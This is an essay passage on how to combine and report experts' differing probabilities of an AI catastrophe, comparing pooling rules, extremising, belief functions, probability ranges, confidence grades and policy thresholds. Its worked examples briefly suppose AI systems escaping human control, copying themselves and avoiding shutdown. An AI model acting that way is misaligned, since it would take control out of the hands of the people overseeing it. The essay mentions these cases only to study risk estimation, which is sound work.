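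Simple Upco is equivalent to multiplying evidence with an even prior, so it treats 50% as carrying no information, which is unsuitable for a rare event. Easwaran and colleagues therefore let the neutral probability vary. In Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny, a friend who gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday has told you nothing new. If people with no special knowledge of AI would put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, an expert who says 10% is giving evidence for a catastrophe, even though 10% is well below 50%.

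The neutral point can also differ from person to person. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about the home team, so that the fan's 60% estimate of a win should count as neutral. A listener could set a higher neutral point for someone who gives high estimates for every kind of catastrophe, and respond only to the part of their concern specific to AI.

The rule becomes dangerous when a panel has many members. Suppose ten experts each put the risk at 10%. With an even prior, multiplying their odds gives a risk of about one in 3.5 billion. With a 1% prior, each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so the pooled risk is almost 100%. Both results are absurd if the experts formed their views by reading the same books, because the calculation then counts one body of evidence ten times.

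Discussion also causes double counting. Suppose you are 80% confident of something and two friends, with separate evidence, are each 60% confident. Multiplying the three odds gives a probability of 90%. But if the friends have already updated on each other's views, each will report 69%, and multiplying the odds then gives 95%, because you have counted both friends twice. Easwaran and colleagues recommend full Bayesian updating for anyone who can manage it and offer Upco as a shortcut.

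In full updating, a group treats the experts' answers as evidence and estimates how likely the experts would be to give them if a catastrophe were coming and if it were not. Dietrich and List point out that it is unclear where the group would get these probabilities or how its members would agree on them. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions under which this ideal gives the same answer as geometric pooling, but they describe the conditions as restrictive.

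### Extremising

Extremising moves an average of the experts' probabilities away from a reference value, to allow for evidence that the experts do not all share. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) argue that differences in what forecasters know often matter more than random error in their estimates. A forecaster who has only part of the evidence should stay fairly close to the prior, so if several such forecasters all lean the same way, their combined evidence supports a probability further from the prior than their average. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that a weighted average of differing forecasts never makes the best use of the forecasters' information.

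The usual method multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves the estimate away from 50%. For Hugo and Grace, the pooled log-odds are −1.74. Doubling them gives −3.48, or 0.03%, exactly the result of multiplying their evidence with an even prior. This is no coincidence. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, and squaring the square root of Hugo's odds times Grace's leaves just their product:

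(√(1/999 × 1/3))² = 1/999 × 1/3

Anyone who doubles the average log-odds of two experts assumes that their evidence is independent and that both started at 50%. With *n* experts, the same assumptions require multiplying the average by *n*, and anyone who uses a smaller factor assumes that the experts' evidence partly overlaps.

Extremising away from 50% always makes a small risk smaller. If the experts started from 1%, or log-odds of −2.00, we should measure the distance from there. The pooled estimate of 1.8%, or −1.74, is 0.26 above that starting point, and doubling the distance gives −1.48, or 3.2%. Doubling the distance therefore divides the estimate by more than 50 when measured from 50%, but nearly doubles it when measured from 1%.

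Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, worked out how much to extremise when the overlap between forecasters' information is unknown. They looked for the rule that does best in the worst case, assuming roughly that each additional forecaster's information adds less than the last. They scored each rule by how much it improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement available to someone who knows everything the forecasters know.

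| Guaranteed share of the possible improvement | Two forecasters | Seven forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one at random | 50% | 14% |
| Average | 71% | 25% |
| Average, extremised away from a known prior | 76% | 31% |

The factor they recommend approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. They derived it for averages of quantities scored by squared error, so it does not automatically apply to log-odds. They also show that no fixed factor can be ideal, because the right amount of extremising ranges from none when all the forecasters have the same information to a lot when their information is independent.

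### How the rules do on resolved questions

Geometric pooling and extremising have performed well on ordinary forecasts. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared pooling rules using forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. An extremised geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than several common rules. Even without extremising, the geometric mean beat the average and the median.

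A comparison on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus gave similar results. These are Brier scores, on which lower is better, with recent forecasts counting for more:

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always say 36%, the share of events that happened | 0.230 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| The same, extremised away from 50% | 0.111 |
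| The same, extremised away from 36% | 0.106 |

The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of forecasts. Without the extra weight on recent forecasts, the average scored 0.138, so adding that weight helped more than switching to the geometric mean. The scores for extremising also somewhat overstate how well it works, because the factor of 1.55 used to extremise away from 50% was chosen to suit these questions, and nobody knew in advance that 36% of the events would happen. On a slightly smaller set of Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 did worse than no extremising on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

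These results may not carry over to catastrophes. The rules hardly differ in the middle of the scale. For estimates of 30% and 50%, the average is 40% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 39.6%. The two rules did about equally well in a 1978 experiment in which groups of four answered general-knowledge questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. Tests on such questions are little help in choosing a rule for estimates of 0.1% and 25%.

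Extremising away from 50% also does little harm when about a third of the events happen, because 50% is not far from a sensible prior. For a catastrophe, a prior of 50% could be far too high. The mistake would barely show up in ordinary scores, because if no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 3.2% gets a Brier score only 0.001 worse than a forecast of 0.03%.

Extremising also works by correcting a particular crowd's underconfidence. Metaculus forecasters as a group were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so an extremising factor that suited their early forecasts would have been too large for the later ones. Nobody can measure whether experts are underconfident about catastrophes. These experts may also have more evidence in common than geopolitical forecasters do, which would weaken the case for extremising.

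### Matching the rule to the disagreement

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pooling strategy works for every occasion. The most important thing to find out is why the experts differ.

If the experts have different evidence, the panel should combine it, ideally by having them share it and then estimate again. If they cannot share it, for example because some of it is confidential, the panel can multiply the likelihood ratios from each expert's evidence, provided it knows roughly what their prior probabilities were and how much their evidence overlaps. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use Upco, a multiplicative pooling rule, to resolve a disagreement between experts.

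If the experts have the same evidence and weigh it differently, multiplying their probabilities would count that evidence twice. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling in this case, since external Bayesianity makes sense when everyone learns the same things. They also distinguish a compromise, which members adopt only when they speak or act for the group, from a consensus that they all come to believe. A committee that has to set one budget may need a compromise. If permissivists are right and both experts are rational, a reader who only wants to know what the experts think may be better off without a pooled figure.

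If one expert has made a mistake, the panel should correct it before pooling. Suppose Hugo meant 0.1% a year, but the question asked about the 24 years to 2050. His estimate should have been 2.4%. Correcting it raises the average only from 12.6% to 13.7%, but raises the geometric result from 1.8% to 8.3%. A more sophisticated rule could not have fixed the error, because 0.1% is a possible answer to the question the panel asked.

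The probabilities alone do not show which of these situations a panel is in. In an extreme example from Neyman and Roughgarden, two people each see the result of a different coin toss and are asked how likely it is that the results match. Each says 50% whether or not they match, even though the two results together give the answer.

A record of considerations and weights, like the one that the procedure for contested arguments would produce, can fill the gap if it also notes who has seen what. Suppose Hugo and Grace would both start at 1% and their records look like this:

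| Consideration | Grace | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished tests in which AI systems escaped control | × 11 | Has not seen them |
| Developers have no fully reliable way to control AI | × 3 | × 1 |
| Early failures would prompt people to fix the problem | × 1 | × 0.1 |
| **Resulting probability** | **25%** | **0.1%** |

The tests are the only private evidence. If Hugo reads them and agrees that they multiply the odds by 11, his estimate rises to 1.1% and Grace's stays at 25%. They would then still disagree about how to weigh two considerations they both know. If they want to compromise on those, the geometric mean of their new odds gives a probability of 5.7%.

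Now suppose Hugo had the private evidence, from a confidential trial of a new control method that divides the odds by 10, and that he and Grace weighed everything else differently. Once Grace reads about the trial, her estimate falls to 3.2%, Hugo's stays at 0.1%, and the geometric compromise is 0.6%. The original estimates were 0.1% and 25% in both cases, but the reasonable compromise is about ten times higher in the first case.

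Real panels will often fall between these cases. Some evidence will be known to only some members, and Dietrich and List note that neither the geometric nor the multiplicative rule is then correct without modification. Experts may also disagree about the likelihood ratio of a private finding after they have all seen it. The record would at least show which part of the gap comes from each source.

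After eight weeks of discussion, the sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 could summarise each other's arguments well, so it would be wrong to multiply their estimates as if they had independent evidence. That leaves the geometric result of 1.8%, the arithmetic result of 12.6%, or no pooled figure. The geometric result would suit two people making random errors around the same answer. But the two groups disagreed about whether long theoretical arguments deserve trust and how fast AI would overtake people, so it seems more natural to suppose that one group was broadly right.

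That favours a linear average, though not necessarily one with equal weights. Giving the concerned group a 50% chance of being right yields 12.6%, and giving it a 10% chance yields 2.6%. Choosing between those weights requires judging how strong the concerned group's case is, which the two groups had spent eight weeks arguing about.

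## Reporting ranges, evidence and confidence instead of one probability

Hugo's 0.1% and Grace's 25% pool to 1.8% or 12.6%, depending on the rule. A reader can't tell from either result how far apart the two experts are or how much evidence they have. A panel can also describe the evidence on each side, give a range of probabilities, or attach a confidence grade to each estimate.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

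In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking each expert for three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen (C), how certain they are that it will not (N), and how much they don't know (I, for ignorance). The approach comes from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

Lohn explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three of the sides, of which one has a star and two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Your numbers for rolling a star are therefore 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and they answer three different questions:

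- **Belief** is C, the strength of the evidence for a star. It is 1/6, because you know of only one star.
- **Plausibility** is 1 − N, which is whatever the evidence has not ruled out. It is 4/6, because all three unseen sides could have stars.
- **Probability**, on Lohn's account, is C / (C + N). It is 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

A single probability can't distinguish an expert who has plenty of evidence from one who has hardly any. Lohn would write the first as [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the second as [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Both give catastrophe a probability of 25%, but its Plausibility is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second.

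Two groups can also differ greatly in probability without disagreeing about the case for catastrophe. The sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 began 250 times apart, and Lohn gives invented answers that would produce their figures:

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

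Here the groups disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is, and therefore about how much remains unknown.

This is possible, but it probably isn't what the groups thought. C can never exceed C / (C + N), so the two groups could share a Belief only if it were 0.1% or less. The concerned group would then have to call itself at least 99.6% ignorant, which would be strange for people chosen as experts. Lohn also thinks the concerned group more likely had a high C and the sceptics a high N.

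### Combining two experts' answers

To combine two experts' judgements, we multiply each of the first expert's three numbers (for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance) by each of the second's. A product counts towards catastrophe if both numbers are for catastrophe, or if one is for catastrophe and the other is for ignorance. The same goes for no catastrophe. If one number is for catastrophe and the other is for no catastrophe, the product counts as conflict. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

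The result depends heavily on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean ignorance, there is no conflict, and Belief in catastrophe is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32. If they mean certainty that there will be no catastrophe, only the product 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 supports catastrophe, and the conflict is 0.29. Yager's rule leaves Belief at 0.03, and Dempster's raises it to 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30% and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

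| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst trusts each expert 30% | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst trusts each expert 30% | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

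When experts leave no room for ignorance, Dempster's rule is the same as multiplicative pooling with a prior of 50%, even though nobody has to state a prior. The experts' odds, 15 to 85 and 20 to 80, multiply to 0.044, which is a probability of 4.2%. If both experts had started from a prior of 1%, multiplicative pooling would combine the same two estimates to 81%.

Yager's rule has a different problem, because its "conflict" does not measure disagreement. The two experts are only five points apart, yet their conflict is 0.29, and it would still be about 0.26 if both had said 15%. If two people each examined a coin and found it fair, the rule would assign 0.25 to heads, 0.25 to tails and 0.5 to ignorance, even though they fully agreed.

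Converting the three numbers back into a probability is no easier. Lohn's formula turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 25%, but splitting the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives about 50%. Lohn describes ignorance as equivalent to an even prior, which fits the second calculation better. The formula also turns [0.15, 0, 0.85] into 100%, although that expert has only slight evidence for a catastrophe and admits knowing very little.

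Lohn acknowledges that the rules disagree and can give odd results, and says the main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately.

### Are three numbers easier to share than weights?

The die example works because a die has six sides, so you can count the ones you haven't seen. Nobody has a similar list of the things that will determine whether AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the information needed for the assessment they know, but two experts who answer "half" may have very different totals in mind.

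Certainty of catastrophe (C) is also ambiguous. In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Belief, the probability that the evidence establishes a claim, is 80% for his guilt and zero for his innocence, because an unreliable witness could still have named the right man. No evidence available today could establish that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, so an expert who interpreted certainty this way would give a C close to zero however worried they were. Another expert might use C for the overall strength of the case for catastrophe. The two experts' numbers would have no common scale, just as grades of "strong" and "weak" have none.

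Some researchers would not assign any number to ignorance. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) uses "ignorance" only for situations in which nobody can meaningfully specify even a plausible range. The review began with about 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still dominate risk management and that many fields make little practical use of the alternatives.

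Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how probable a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence for it is, and how strong the evidence against it is. These questions are still worth asking because the answers would show which side of the evidence experts disagree about. A panel could report the answers without using a formula.

### Ranges of probability

An expert who can't defend a single probability can give a lower and an upper one. Statisticians call these imprecise probabilities, and their meaning is clearer than that of a statement of ignorance. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens. An expert whose range is 20% to 60% would buy the ticket for 20 cents or less, sell it for 60 cents or more, and do neither in between. An expert whose range is 0% to 100% would neither buy nor sell at any price between $0 and $1.

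A range is different from a probability distribution over probabilities. An expert whose distribution gives equal weight to 20% and 60% should bet as if the chance were 40%, so the spread doesn't affect the bet.

In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked experts for probability ranges because the evidence was poor. The questions covered five changes that global warming might trigger: a major weakening of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the loss of at least half of the Amazon rainforest, and a more persistent El Niño. Nine of the 52 experts who took part declined to give probabilities.

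In the questionnaire, experts first said whether the event was more likely to happen than not, then ruled out phrases such as "very likely" that did not fit their view, and finally gave lower and upper limits for its probability. A third of the ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points. The lower limit was zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming. By setting the lower limit at zero, experts could take a possibility seriously without committing to a positive probability, which may reduce the tendency for an event to seem more likely just because someone has asked about it.

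Kriegler and colleagues then averaged the ranges of the experts who knew each subject best and calculated the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes. They did this with equal weights, and again with weights that could vary between zero and twice the equal share, choosing whichever weights gave the lowest result. These are the lower limits:

| Warming by 2200, relative to 2000 | Equal weights | Varying weights |
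|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The upper limits were close to 100% in every case but one, so they were almost uninformative. But the lower limits were useful on their own. A lower limit of 56% made it hard to dismiss the five changes as remote. One assessment of climate damage from that period gave only a 6.8% chance of losing a quarter of world output with 6°C of warming, though the two figures are not directly comparable because nobody knew how much damage the five changes would do.

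People used the ranges despite their width. Lam and Majszak (2022) report that research on tipping points still often relies on this survey or one of the few others like it, so many later papers depend on the same small group of experts. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) also allows experts to give limits on a probability instead of a single figure.

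A survey on AI catastrophe would probably produce a less useful lower limit than the climate survey did. Suppose Hugo's range is 0.01% to 1% and Grace's is 5% to 50%. With equal weights, the average is 2.5% to 25.5%. If the weights can vary as freely as in the climate survey, either expert's weight can fall to zero, and the range becomes 0.01% to 50%. The climate survey's lower limit was high because even cautious experts thought that strong warming would probably trigger something. AI experts don't agree in this way, so the lower limit would depend mostly on how much weight the sceptics receive.

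### Confidence and stakes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, often reports two judgements together. One is a probability phrase, such as "likely" (at least 66%), "very likely" (at least 90%) or "virtually certain" (at least 99%). The other is a level of confidence, on an ordinal scale from very low to very high, which reflects the evidence behind the statement and how far experts agree. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, gives examples from the panel's 2021 report, about how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled:

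- Likely between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence)
- Virtually certain to be above 1.5°C (high confidence)
- Very likely below 5°C (medium confidence)

*Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) uses two urns to show why confidence matters as well as probability. You have drawn two balls from the first urn, and one was black. You have drawn a million from the second, and half were black. For both urns, your best estimate of the probability that the next ball is black is 50%, but you should be much more confident in that estimate for the second. For the first, you could be highly confident only in a wide range of probabilities.

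Each expert or panel can hold a series of nested probability ranges, with low confidence in the narrow ones and high confidence in the wide ones. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares this to a scientific community with a few leading scientists at its centre, surrounded by the professors and then by everyone else. The community holds a claim with some confidence if all its leading scientists accept it, and with high confidence if every member does.

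Hill's rule for using these ranges is that higher-stakes decisions should rely only on beliefs held with more confidence. For example, two patients might each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that requires invasive treatment, but one patient's tests all agree while the other's contradict each other. Under standard decision theory, both should get the same treatment. Hill thinks a doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the patient whose tests conflict.

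In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, the philosophers Roussos, Bradley and Frigg apply the rule to an insurer pricing a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in a given year. Ten models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%. The insurer starts with the model that has the best record and adds the others in turn, which widens the range and makes the insurer more confident in it. The price must cover $5,000 in capital costs plus the expected payout, calculated from the highest probability in the range.

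| Confidence required | Range | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Medium | 0.68–0.76% | $5,760 |
| High | 0.61–0.91% | $5,910 |

This insurer regards the stakes as moderately high and chooses medium confidence. The usual method, a weighted average of the models, gives 0.72% and a price of $5,720, but doesn't reflect how much the models disagree. Insurers told Roussos, Bradley and Frigg that they sometimes increase the average because they don't trust it. Doubling the average would raise the price to $6,440, which is higher than any of the ten models justifies.

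This approach also divides the work sensibly between experts, who say which ranges the evidence supports and how well, and officials, who decide how much confidence a decision requires. However, Hill recognises that one expert's "medium" may be another's "high", and he proposes a scale to calibrate them. A benchmark such as draws from an urn could help. If two experts both say that their evidence for an estimate is about as good as ten draws, they mean more nearly the same thing than if they both say "low confidence".

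The insurer could build up its ranges because it had a model to start from. If there is no defensible central estimate, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg would use only the widest range. Experts on AI catastrophe are in roughly that position, since no record shows whether the sceptics' estimates or those of the concerned experts should be at the centre. Hill's rule also leads to the widest range, because the stakes are extremely high.

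### Should governments use such numbers?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against governments relying on these estimates at all, partly on grounds of legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if the forecasters can't explain their numbers. This matters especially when a policy burdens some people more than others, as a ban on companies releasing AI models openly would.

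Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and one common scoring rule penalises forecasters far more for underestimating a rare event than for overestimating it. Readers might also misinterpret reliable numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her estimate of 15% optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor would only call an estimate optimistic if it were about a thousand times lower.

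Harford questions whether even an accurate forecast would help. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company had not seriously considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of AI catastrophe was 5% would still not know whether to worry more about engineered diseases or about AI systems that escape human control. A list of the experts' considerations would be more useful for deciding that.

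The philosopher Huw Price gives the main reply to the first objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities when they cannot avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, no large trials could have settled how safe it was. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. If NASA had rejected both figures, it would still have had to decide whether to launch.

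Price is right that choices imply estimates, but a choice usually implies only a limit on the risk, not a particular figure. If a measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.01%, a government that rejects it is acting as though the risk is lower, unless it doubts that the measure would work or has a better use for the money. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements too when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain.

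Price also argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it needs to be before we take it seriously. That is a good reason to investigate a risk and pay for cheap precautions, but a weaker reason to take expensive ones, which could do great harm if the danger turns out to be small. It doesn't make the estimates any more reliable either, so a government still needs better reasons than an expert's estimate to justify a costly restriction.

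Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The second condition is stricter than it needs to be, since it would rule out fire insurance, which is worth buying only because the risk of fire is not negligible. But the first condition suggests a practical way to use experts' estimates without pooling them.

### Testing a decision across the range

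A policy is worth its cost if the risk is above a certain threshold:

threshold = cost / (loss from a catastrophe × share of the risk that the policy removes)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government treats an AI catastrophe as a loss of $1,000 trillion and is considering three policies:

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Hugo (0.1%) | Grace (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
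| Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities | $1 billion | 1% | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| Strict limits on the most capable systems | $20 trillion | 20% | 10% | No | Yes |
| A ban on advanced AI for decades | $300 trillion | 50% | 60% | No | No |

Hugo and Grace would give the same advice about testing and about a ban, so the government doesn't need to know which of them is right, and pooling their estimates would add nothing.

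The strict limits are different, because the threshold falls between the two estimates. If the government used a pooled figure here, the choice of pooling rule would decide the policy, because the average of 12.6% is above the threshold and the geometric result of 1.8% is below it. An official who saw only one of these numbers would not know that the experts disagreed about the policy, or that a statistician had in effect decided it by choosing the rule.

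Experts may disagree about how much a policy would help as well as about the risk. If Hugo thinks that testing would remove only 0.05% of the risk, his threshold rises to 0.2% and he would reject testing. A panel should therefore ask each expert for the risk with and without each policy. The size of the loss depends on values. If the government counted every person who might ever live, the loss could become so large that almost any policy would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how we live.

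Decision rules for ranges do not remove the difficulty. The insurer's rule ranks options by their worst expected result across the range. At Grace's 25%, the expected loss is $250 trillion without the limits and $220 trillion with them, including their cost, so the rule recommends the limits. Hugo's estimate doesn't affect this. If another panellist joined and put the risk at 70%, the rule would rank the ban above doing nothing, even if everyone else on the panel thought it absurd. Hill also discusses a rule that ranks one option above another only if it is better at every probability in the range. That rule recommends testing but doesn't settle whether to adopt the limits.

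A pooled figure is reasonable when the estimates are close together or seem to differ only by random error. Someone who has to divide a budget among dozens of risks may also need one number for each, preferably with the range beside it. But when the experts fall into two camps that know the same arguments, and an important decision depends on which camp is right, the disagreement is what officials most need to know about. A panel could report it like this:

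> Half the panel put the risk near 0.1% and half near 25%. Both groups have seen the same evidence and disagree mainly about whether to trust long theoretical arguments. Both support testing, and neither supports a ban. Strict limits would be justified only if the risk is above 10%, and the panel is divided on whether it is.

Officials would still have to decide about the limits, but they could look for options they would not have seen from a single figure. They might draft the limits now and impose them only after a warning sign that mattered to both groups in the 2023 study, such as a test showing that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Hugo might accept a law on those terms, and Grace might prefer it to no law.
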